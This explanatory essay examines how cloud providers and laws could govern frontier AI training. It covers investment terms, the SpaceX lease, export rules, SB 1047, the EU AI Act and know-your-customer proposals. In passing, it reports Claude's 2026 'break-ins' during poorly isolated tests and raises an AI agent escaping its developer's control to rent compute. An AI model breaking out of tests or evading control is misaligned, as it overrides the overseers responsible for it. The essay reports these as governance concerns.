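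Both companies hold Class N shares, which gain voting rights only when an unrelated buyer acquires them. Amazon also has no board seat and no right to send an observer. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic's seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters through a single special share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body Anthropic created to balance profit against its public mission, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Amazon therefore couldn't vote to stop or speed up a training run.

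The caps are harder to interpret. Amazon owns more than 12% of the company, so its cap presumably counts shares differently. Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares, and converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.8%. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* quotes the filing's statement that Amazon "has elected not to waive" the cap, which suggests that the cap is partly Amazon's own choice. Even if Amazon waived it, the extra shares would probably be non-voting too.

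The funding conditions may have more effect than the shares. Amazon releases its financing in $5 billion stages as Anthropic reaches agreed amounts of computing capacity, and Google can tie its money to Anthropic's revenue. If Anthropic delayed a new model for three months to finish testing it, it might miss a revenue target and receive Google's money later, or not at all. Both conditions reward growth, so if they affect safety at all, they probably discourage caution slightly.

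This pressure is weaker now that Anthropic has so much cash. A delayed $5 billion would have mattered far more in 2023, when Amazon first invested. A provider could also use the same method for safety, for example by releasing a stage of its investment only after an outside evaluator had tested the latest model. Neither Amazon nor Google is known to have done so.

Outsiders can't rule out that a provider has set Anthropic a safety condition, because Anthropic blacked out large parts of the agreements. Rijo reports that the hidden details include Google's revenue targets and the units in which Amazon measures capacity. The exhibits he lists include financing agreements with AWS, Google and Broadcom, and a chip lease, but no separate contract for cloud services. If a provider had put a safety condition in its cloud contract, these exhibits probably wouldn't show it.

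### Capacity, chips and customers

A provider can affect a developer's plans by having machines available when others don't. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but its revenue and usage grew 80-fold on an annualised basis in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. Anthropic had to limit how much customers could use Claude. In May it rented an entire data centre from Elon Musk's SpaceX and immediately raised some of those limits.

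When capacity is scarce, a provider that supplies one developer may be unable to meet another's demand. Axios notes that in 2024 OpenAI took capacity originally intended for Musk. FTC staff warned that partnerships could give providers a reason to restrict computing power for developers they hadn't invested in, but presented this as a risk to watch rather than a finding.

Providers also use their contracts to promote their own chips. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, as part of the same deal that included Anthropic's ten-year spending commitment. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* describes the deal as locking Anthropic into several generations of Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic said it was already training and running Claude on more than a million Trainium2 chips.

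The AI chips that cloud providers design tie developers to them because the chips come with their own software. FTC staff noted that in early 2025 the chips Amazon, Google and Microsoft designed weren't for sale, and developers could use them only through their designer's cloud. Anthropic reduced the problem by using several kinds of chip. In October 2025 it arranged to get up to a million of Google's TPUs, although it still called Amazon its "primary training partner", according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025). Google has since let other companies supply some of its chips.

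Developers also influence providers. Some of the partnerships the FTC studied included plans to develop chips together, so a large developer can ask its provider for hardware that suits its models. The hardware affects how much training costs and how long it takes, but has no obvious effect on whether the developer tests a model for dangerous abilities.

A provider can also influence developers by controlling access to its customers. More than 100,000 customers run Claude on Amazon Bedrock alone. A provider could refuse to sell a new model until it passed the provider's own safety tests. Microsoft's separate review of products built on OpenAI's models came close to this. Such a review could keep a model out of Microsoft's products, but OpenAI could still release it in ChatGPT, and since April 2026 OpenAI has been free to offer its models on every other cloud.

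### The SpaceX lease

SpaceX is the only provider whose chief has publicly threatened to take computing power back from a frontier developer on safety grounds. In February 2026 Musk called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that Musk's AI company had built to train its model, Grok. The site had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and SpaceX had already moved its own training to a newer site, Colossus 2.

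Musk said he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff and was impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes a later post in which Musk claimed a right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". Willison, a software developer, assumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new kind of supply risk for Anthropic.

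It isn't clear that the contract contains such a right. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, found no mention of it in the official announcement and couldn't establish whether it was in the agreement. Later press accounts of both companies' share prospectuses describe the fees, the minimum terms and the notice period, but mention no clause about harm to humanity. Until someone publishes the contract, Musk's post is mainly evidence of what he wanted people to believe.

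The lease also turned out to be shorter than it first looked. Verdict's *Anthropic secures $45bn SpaceX deal for Claude AI computing power* reported that SpaceX's prospectus described payments of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and that either side could end the lease with 90 days' notice. Musk then said that SpaceX had committed to only 180 days, after which either company could give the 90 days' notice. According to Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO*, the prospectus hadn't disclosed the 180-day term, which made the income look more secure than it was.

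Musk gave a commercial reason for the lease's short term. He said that SpaceX had asked for it and might need the machines back if computing power became very scarce, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. He also promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp". Notice clauses don't normally require a party to give a reason for ending a contract, so if SpaceX ended the lease, outsiders might not be able to tell whether Musk was worried about Claude or wanted the chips for Grok.

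The companies have expanded the deal since May to include capacity at Colossus 2. Anthropic could now pay up to $120.5 billion by 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that the fixed periods end in January and March 2027. If SpaceX gave notice at the first opportunity, Anthropic would lose access to the machines around the end of April and the end of June 2027.

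Without a special clause, SpaceX would be slow to cut Anthropic off in an emergency. If Claude did something terrible in December 2026, SpaceX might have to wait more than four months to recover any machines, unless Anthropic had also broken its contract. From spring 2027, either company could leave within 90 days at any time. SpaceX could then use the threat of leaving much more easily than Amazon can under its ten-year contract.

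In late July, Anthropic disclosed Claude's break-ins, which provided one rough test of how seriously Musk meant his warning. SpaceX isn't known to have reclaimed anything afterward, and the two companies kept signing and amending agreements until October. Musk could fairly say that three break-ins during badly isolated tests didn't amount to harming humanity, but the episode suggests that his threshold is high or that he has little wish to enforce it.

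SpaceX would also lose a lot of money. In the third quarter of 2026 it got 34.5% of its revenue from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. According to an unconfirmed summary of an Anthropic meeting with analysts, which circulated online on 11 November, the lease wouldn't continue beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. As of 17 November there were no reports that either company had given notice.

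## When does the law require a provider to act?

As of December 2026, the law requires a cloud provider to check on a customer's training, or refuse to host it, mainly when the customer has ties to China or another country under a US arms embargo. Neither US federal law nor the EU's AI Act requires a provider to check how an American developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains its models. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required this, but the governor vetoed it.

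| Measure | What triggers it | The cloud provider's duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-check proposal (US, January 2024) | A foreign customer; for reports, the training of a large model | Verify identity and report the training | Apparently never made final |
| Guidance on military and weapons uses (US, May 2025) | Knowledge of what the model is for, whatever its size | Get a licence or refuse | Explains rules already in force |
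| Remote-access rule (US, November 2026) | The power of more than about 750 H100 chips, abroad, for a company from a restricted country | Get a licence and check who owns the customer | In force since 19 November |
| Remote Access Security Act (US) | Foreign access that the Commerce Department considers a serious risk | Whatever the department later requires | Passed by the House, not law |
| SB 1047 (California) | Enough computing power for a run above 10²⁶ FLOP that costs over $100 million | Check identity and purpose, and be able to shut the run down | Vetoed in September 2024 |
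| AI Act (EU) | A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | None for renting out the machines | In force |

### Identity checks for foreign customers

The January 2024 proposal grew out of concern about foreign hackers, who could rent American servers, attack from them and disappear before investigators identified them. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers. The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Proposes Rulemaking on Infrastructure as a Service, Artificial Intelligence* explains that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 extended the plan to AI training.

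The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that runs export controls, combined the two orders in a draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer. If a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would also have had to report the customer's name, address, phone number and internet address, according to FedScoop.

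The draft rule covered companies that rent out processing, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. The providers' own responsible-AI policies leave out this raw compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition of a large AI model was broad enough to cover any model above a certain size, whatever its purpose. The draft left that size for the Secretary of Commerce to set.

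Until Commerce chose its own figures, the reporting duty in Biden's order would apply to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, on a cluster in one data centre with a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations a second. The 100,000-chip run from the earlier example, whose chips have a combined peak speed of 10²⁰, would meet both thresholds.

But the provider would have had to report that run only if the developer was foreign, so AWS would not have had to report it if the developer was Anthropic. The provider would also not have had to stop the training, although Commerce could separately have told providers to refuse accounts to particular foreign people or countries.

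The Bureau of Industry and Security took comments on the draft rule until 29 April 2024. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the rule's provisions on training. Trump's own 2021 order could still support the identity checks, but there is no sign that Commerce made them final.

### Training for military and weapons uses

Export controls normally apply to things that cross a border, such as a crate of chips. In May 2025 Commerce explained how its existing rules could also apply to training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) concerns models trained for companies based in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", a list of countries under American arms embargoes that includes China, Russia and Iran. (The rest of this section calls all of these restricted countries.)

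A company may need a licence if it knows that such a model will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This applies to a chipmaker that sells chips to a data-centre company for training the model, a data-centre company that starts training it on chips it already has, and any American person or company that provides a service or other support. An American cloud provider could therefore need a licence to rent out machines for the training, even if no chips move.

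The statement has no compute threshold, so a small model for designing a nerve agent could require a licence even though a huge model for translating novels might not. Judging a model by its purpose matches the danger better than counting FLOP, but it only works if the provider finds out what the model is for.

Under the export rules, a company "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, and the company may not deliberately avoid finding out. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes smugglers' schemes and lists warning signs and suitable checks for companies. An acceptable-use policy places no such duty on the provider, so AWS breaks no promise if it never asks what a customer is training.

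Commerce can also punish a foreign cloud provider that hasn't broken the rules. If the provider trains military models for a restricted country, Commerce may add it to the Entity List, a blacklist that cuts companies off from American technology. This could put a company that rents out Nvidia chips out of business.

### Renting chips outside the United States

The guidance left a large gap, because most Chinese AI companies train commercial models. They couldn't buy the best American chips, but they could rent them in a third country such as Malaysia. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier Commerce advice that providing computing power as a service fell outside the export rules, since the provider wasn't sending the user any goods, software or technology.

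In November 2026 Commerce changed course and issued a rule on remote access. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting chips in third countries. It added that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

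Under the new rule, a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will give companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". To get this number for a chip, Commerce multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

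990 × 16 = 15,840, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 chips

*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that TechCrunch reached a similar figure of about 750 H100s. This limit is strict in practice. It restricts speed, whereas 10²⁶ FLOP is a total, so a patient customer could stay below it and still do a lot of training. But at 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would do only about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days and would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The 100,000-chip run is more than 130 times over the limit.

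A customer can't avoid the limit by spreading its work over several sites, because the rule counts linked data centres together. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers customers that train or provide models for companies from restricted countries. For example, if a Singaporean startup rented 2,000 H100s in Japan and used them all to train a model for a Chinese retailer, the data centre would need a licence.

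The rule still applies after delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre buys chips for European customers, the operator must get permission to rent them to a Chinese company later. Chip suppliers are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre won't answer, the supplier has to resolve the doubt before shipping anything.

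Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 November as the rule's effective date. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Commerce is taking comments until 19 January and could still change the details. It has exempted computing power used only to recommend products or content, such as the next video on a social network, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement.

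The rule makes no exception for American companies' data centres abroad, according to WilmerHale. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes it as covering operators outside the United States, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia may fall outside it. The May 2025 guidance would still apply if the model was for military intelligence.

Commerce has set similar conditions even for chips it allows into China. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires a buyer there to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely and keep out prohibited parties. So a Chinese company that rents out licensed American chips may have a more specific legal duty to check its customers than AWS has when it rents a similar cluster to an American developer.

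### The bills in Congress

Commerce may not have the power to regulate rented chips in this way. The 2018 law behind the export rules covers exports and transfers of goods, software and technology, and Commerce had supported a bill to add remote access. If an affected data centre operator sued, it would probably argue that Commerce had asked Congress for this power because Commerce didn't already have it.

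The House passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, 2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025 (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

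The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. The Commerce Department would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It could then require licences and punish violations, including negligent ones, though the bill doesn't lower the standard of proof for crimes. The bill contains no compute threshold or list of checks. Commerce would write those later and would have to keep two congressional committees informed.

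*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly and recommends a broader definition. Neither version of the bill would let Commerce regulate an American developer that trains on American machines.

By early December the idea had moved into other legislation. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act, which includes limits on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, to the annual defence bill. Congress hadn't yet voted on the final text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the limits will probably become law.

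Another proposal, the Cloud Security Act introduced by two House members in June 2026, would allow but not require providers to report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Providers probably need a law for this partly because American privacy law restricts what they may give the government without a legal order.

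### California's cluster duties

California's SB 1047 came closest to requiring providers to check on frontier training by anyone, American or foreign. It mostly regulated developers, but one section applied to operators of computing clusters. The bill borrowed its definition of a cluster from Biden's order, as machines joined by a very fast network, with a peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second.

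The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. The operator had to:

- get the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- repeat these checks before each use, if the customer kept coming back for that much computing power
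- record the internet addresses that the customer used, and when
- keep records of its checks for seven years and show them to the attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly all the machines that the customer was using to train or run models.

These duties are modest for a company that sells capacity in billion-dollar contracts. The bill required the operator to have the ability to carry out a shutdown but didn't specify when to use it. A provider that suspected a dangerous run would still have had to rely on its contract, a court order or the developer's agreement.

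The penalties for operators were also small. A first violation could cost up to $50,000, a later one up to $100,000, and a group of related violations up to $10 million. On average, Anthropic pays Amazon $10 million about every eight hours. The attorney general could also have asked a court to order compliance, which a large provider would have taken more seriously than a fine.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He didn't discuss the cluster duties in his veto message. A year later, California passed a narrower frontier AI law, SB 53, which required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but didn't cover cluster operators.

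### Why the AI Act regulates the developer

The EU's AI Act uses the word "provider" for the company that develops an AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. If Anthropic trains Claude on Amazon's machines, Anthropic is the provider in this sense and Amazon is merely a supplier. (Amazon becomes one too when it sells its own Nova models in Europe.)

The Act's duties for large models therefore fall on the developer. Once a developer meets the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or knows that it will, it has two weeks to notify the European Commission. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce any risks serious enough to affect society as a whole, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

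This follows the usual pattern of European product law. The company that makes a product and sells it under its name has to show that it is safe, while the owner of a factory doesn't have to certify the cars a tenant builds there. The approach makes sense for AI too, since the developer chooses the data, runs the tests and can change the model, while the cloud company normally can't see any of this. Its weakness is that it depends on the developer's own reports, because no one else has to tell the Commission if a developer rents 100,000 chips and doesn't report it.

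The Act's most relevant rule for suppliers covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies that supply tools or services for these systems, which can include training services, must agree in writing to give the developer the information and technical access it needs to comply, but they do not have to check whether it complies.

Other European laws for cloud companies don't change this. The Data Act, which took effect in September 2025, makes it easier for customers to switch providers, so if anything it weakens a provider's leverage over a developer. The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission announced in 2025, is a plan to build more data centres in Europe and depend less on foreign suppliers.

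The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies, including cloud storage services, to tell the police if they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A provider that happened to find a customer's plans for a biological weapon would probably have to report them. But it would have no duty to look for such plans, because the same law bars EU governments from making hosting companies monitor everything their customers store.

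A developer that ignored its duties under the AI Act would arguably breach the ban on illegal use in its cloud provider's acceptable-use policy. The provider would then have grounds to suspend the developer, but no obligation to do so.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government tried to pressure Anthropic, through its business partners, to loosen its restrictions on military use of Claude. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted contracts that allowed "all lawful uses".

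In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are military contractors, so his announcement, read literally, would have forced them to stop renting machines to Anthropic and stop selling Claude. That could have crippled the company within weeks.

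None of them did this. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep offering Claude to everyone except the Defense Department, and it filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Amazon and Google also kept selling Claude for work unrelated to defence. All three kept supplying computing power. They had good commercial reasons to read the order narrowly, but they also seem to have been right about the law, because the statutes behind the designation concern what the government buys rather than who its contractors may do business with.

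The courts split over the designation because Hegseth had used two statutes. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that the first defines a supply-chain risk mostly in terms of sabotage or other malicious acts by an adversary. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled the designation unlawful under that statute. The second covers "any person" who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under it.

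In the Washington case, the government didn't need to show that Anthropic had bad intentions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse lawful military tasks. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that her colleagues had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress meant. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

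As a result, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Amazon couldn't use Claude to build software for the army, for example, but it can still rent a million chips to Anthropic. The ruling doesn't cover other federal agencies.

The case shows a risk of having governments act through cloud providers. Hegseth demanded fewer limits on a model, and a later government could be tempted to use a law that let officials cut off a developer's computing for safety reasons to make a similar demand or pursue some other aim. The risk depends on how the law is written. A duty to check identities and keep records would have given Hegseth very little leverage, whereas a general power to order shutdowns would have given him what he appeared to want.

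### How a legal duty changes the provider's incentives

A provider that sets its own rule on training can lose customers to competitors that don't have one. If Microsoft required a safety review before every large training run and Amazon didn't, a developer in a hurry could go to Amazon. A law requiring the review would apply to both, so neither would lose the customer to the other by complying.

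A legal duty to cut off service also lowers the provider's legal risk. In the earlier example of a 90-day suspension, the worst case for Amazon was that it had no right to cut Anthropic off. If the law forbade the service, Amazon would have a much stronger defence, because courts don't normally make a company carry out a contract that has become illegal. A clear legal duty would also make it harder for Anthropic to claim that Amazon had acted to hurt a competitor.

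Export law carries penalties large enough to worry even Amazon, whereas an acceptable-use policy has no penalty for a provider that fails to enforce it. Deliberate export violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, and civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. If the authorities counted a $1 billion contract for rented machines as one transaction, the fine could in theory be $2 billion.

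Companies sometimes respond before a law passes. As Congress prepared to require location tracking for exported AI chips, Nvidia announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software that can track the chips' location, according to Eastland. Nvidia and other chip companies had earlier called such tracking untested and possibly unworkable. The timing doesn't prove that the bill caused the change, but Nvidia had no other obvious reason to impose this requirement on its customers.

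A provider can more easily meet a duty to report a training run than a duty to judge whether the model is too dangerous. Under the 2024 proposal, Amazon would have told the government about a foreign training run and left officials to make that judgment about a rival's model. The government would then need people who could understand the reports and act on them quickly.

Legal duties can also make providers too cautious. A provider that faces a large fine for accepting the wrong customer but no penalty for rejecting a harmless one will probably reject some harmless ones. For example, a Vietnamese university with a Chinese donor might find it simpler to rent fewer chips than to prove who controls its budget.

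### Privacy, cost and foreign customers

The privacy objection depends on what the provider has to find out. Checking a company's name, owners and payment details is normal in banking, and a provider already knows most of this about anyone who rents 100,000 chips. The 2024 proposal would have extended these checks to every foreign customer of an American cloud, including a student in Brazil with one small server. None of these American measures requires a provider to read customers' code or data. A law that did would conflict with the confidentiality that providers have promised and in some cases built into their machines.

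Costs fall hardest on small companies. Amazon can afford a department that traces who owns its customers, but a regional data centre may have only a few dozen staff. WilmerHale points out that the November rule requires checks on customers' own customers, and that its limit is less than half the amount that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 let companies export without a licence. A higher limit would spare many small data centres. A limit of 10,000 H100s, for example, would be far below the scale of frontier training, but it would let Chinese companies train much larger models than they can now, which Commerce wants to prevent.

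American companies worry most about losing business abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule would have set up licences and quotas for chips across most of the world, but Commerce never enforced it. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained in *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) that the rule covered ordinary products "regardless of use case or cluster size" and risked undermining American leadership. The industry had an interest in selling more chips, but its complaint about breadth was fair. The November rule is narrower because it depends mostly on who uses the computing power.

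Foreign customers also can't avoid the November rule just by choosing a non-American cloud, because it applies to American chips wherever they are. They would need a data centre whose chips don't depend on American technology, and those chips would usually be slower and harder to get. A safety duty that covered only American cloud providers would be easier to avoid, because a developer could rent the same Nvidia chips from a company in Norway or the Gulf. Other countries could prevent this by passing similar laws, or the United States could attach the duty to the chips, as it has already done to keep them from Chinese companies.

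## Could providers' rules be made to govern frontier training?

A cloud provider could write a rule on frontier training in less than a page and check compliance with most of it without looking at a customer's code or data. The rule would probably do little by itself, because a developer that disliked it could rent from another provider or train on its own machines. Researchers have suggested stronger versions since 2023, but most of them need a government to make every provider follow the same rule.

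### Checking who the customer is

The simplest proposal is modelled on banking rules. American banks have to find out who their customers are and report suspicious payments. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out very large amounts of computing power. The US government would set a compute threshold and review it regularly. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were among the leading models at the time.

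A customer that wanted more than this would have to prove that it legally existed, name its directors, and identify anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it. It would also have to say in general terms what the computing power was for. The provider would report customers that matched the government's description of a high risk. Warning signs could include unclear funding, or a request for far more computing power than the best current models need.

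A customer might also cross the threshold gradually, so Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of it. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the 100,000-chip run described earlier would trigger these warnings after about 14 and 23 days and cross the threshold after 29. If the customer hadn't completed the checks by then, the provider would cut off its access.

Banking is a mixed precedent. Egan and Heim report that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985 because regulators didn't enforce them. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Some bank customers responded by splitting their payments to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, and a developer might try to split up a training project in a similar way. US financial institutions also spent about $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. A scheme for computing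 power should cost far less, because most cloud customers use nowhere near enough to need checking.

Like workload classification, identity checks would reveal more about an unfamiliar customer than about Anthropic or OpenAI. They might also stop an AI agent that had escaped its developer's control from renting machines, because the agent would have to pass as a real legal entity. Egan and Heim raised this idea in a 2023 footnote, and it seems less far-fetched after the break-ins of 2026.

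A government could attach other conditions to the checks, and this part of the scheme matters more for American developers. If Congress required certain safety practices, a provider could ask for proof of them before giving a developer access to its machines. The government could also order a provider to pause or end service to a customer that broke the rules.

### Four jobs for a provider

In 2024, Heim, Egan and their colleagues expanded this idea in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They proposed four roles for providers and judged how practical each was with the technology of the time.

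| Role | What the provider would do | How practical it was in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and training data from theft | Good enough against opportunists, but not against well-funded experts |
| Record keeper | Keep records of who used how much computing power | Very practical, since providers already keep many of these records |
| Verifier | Check customers' identities and what they say about their training | Practical for identity and size, but not for details of code or data |
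| Enforcer | Limit or refuse service to customers that break the rules | Easy for a whole account, but not possible for one model without seeing the customer's code or data |

Suppose a law required developers to notify the government before a very large training run. The provider would ask for proof of the notification before it supplied the chips. If the customer said it was training several small models instead, the provider would compare that claim with its own records and ask about any mismatch. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the provider could slow the job down, reduce the customer's capacity, impose a fine or tell the regulator before it considered closing the account.

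Heim and colleagues want to keep verification separate from enforcement. A provider might have to act on information from the police that its own checks had missed, and some violations it found might call for a milder response than cutting off the customer. The separation would be more valuable if different organisations did the two jobs, because Amazon would find it harder to exaggerate a rival's breach and punish the rival for it.

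They also point out that providers could add AI safety conditions to their own terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a law.

### A way to pause training

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes a much more ambitious proposal, that governments should be able to stop any training run in the world that uses more than a set amount of computing. One of the eight authors belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development.

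Their system has three parts. Manufacturers would build limits into the chips, so that a large cluster could shut down automatically if it passed the threshold. Governments would track chips from the factory to the user, partly through know-your-customer checks. Laws would control how many chips companies could make and where they could sell them. Al Ramiah and colleagues think the system would probably collapse if any one part were missing. For example, a law against large training runs would be hard to enforce if nobody knew where the chips were.

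They prefer a compute threshold to tests for dangerous capabilities, because a test can miss a danger that nobody thought to look for. But they accept that any fixed threshold will become outdated as developers learn to get the same performance with less compute. They would have experts lower it when a new model matches an older one with fewer operations.

The plan is a long way from working. Some of the changes to chips aren't ready for use, and Al Ramiah and colleagues don't claim that governments are willing to cooperate. A cloud provider couldn't create such a pause alone, since it could stop only its own customers. Still, their point that numbers become outdated applies to cloud contracts too. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon runs until 2036, and a threshold that was sensible in 2026 would probably be much too high by then.

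### A clause that would cover training

A provider could put the more modest parts of these proposals into a contract now. The following clause is an illustration, with "we" meaning the provider:

1. This clause applies to any training run that the customer expects to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any part of the run on other companies' machines. We will review this number every year.
2. Before the run starts, the customer must name the company responsible for it and a senior manager whom we can reach at any time.
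3. The customer must publish a safety framework that explains which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what safeguards it uses and when it would stop training.
4. An independent evaluator must confirm to us that it has tested the customer's most capable existing model against this framework. It must test the new model halfway through training and report to us again.
5. If the customer hasn't met one of these conditions, we will give it 14 days to do so. After that, we may suspend the machines that are doing the run, but no others. We may suspend them immediately if the evaluator reports a serious and urgent danger.
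6. During a suspension, we will keep the customer's saved copies of the model. An independent arbitrator will settle any dispute within ten days.

The first evaluation has to use an older model because the new one doesn't exist yet. The halfway test might reveal an alarming ability early, but it couldn't show that the finished model would be safe, since a model can gain abilities late in training or afterwards.

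The threshold applies to a single run, not to the customer's total computing. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as the final training run, because developers experiment first. If the clause counted all of a customer's computing, it would apply to Anthropic permanently, even in a month when Anthropic only used its models to answer users' questions.

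### How well would the clause work?

A provider that wants to influence training needs a rule that covers the run, a way to detect breaches, the ability to act on them, and a customer that can't get the compute elsewhere. The model clause would supply the rule, because it applies to training on raw compute as well as on managed AI services. But like Microsoft's mining ban, it might not bind existing customers until they renewed.

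A provider could also detect violations fairly easily, because it would mostly check documents. It can see whether a developer has published a safety framework, and its billing records put an upper limit on the size of a run. If a customer declared a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and then rented enough chips for 3 × 10²⁶, the provider would have good reason to ask why.

The provider would find it harder to tell whether the evaluation was any good. A developer could choose a friendly evaluator, or give a strict one two days and very little access. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for outside evaluators such as METR to work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. A provider could reasonably trust such an evaluator's report much more than one from a consultant who had only read the developer's slides.

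The clause would make a suspension legally safer. In the earlier example of a 90-day suspension, Amazon's greatest risk was being wrong about whether Anthropic had breached the contract. Amazon could prove that a report was missing much more easily than it could prove that a model was too dangerous. The suspension would also probably be short, since the developer could end it by supplying the report. But no contract wording can guarantee that Amazon would be willing to upset a very large customer.

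### Could the developer go elsewhere?

The clause can't stop a developer from renting from a provider with laxer terms. Egan and Heim warn that customers who care a lot about privacy might likewise move to countries with weaker rules.

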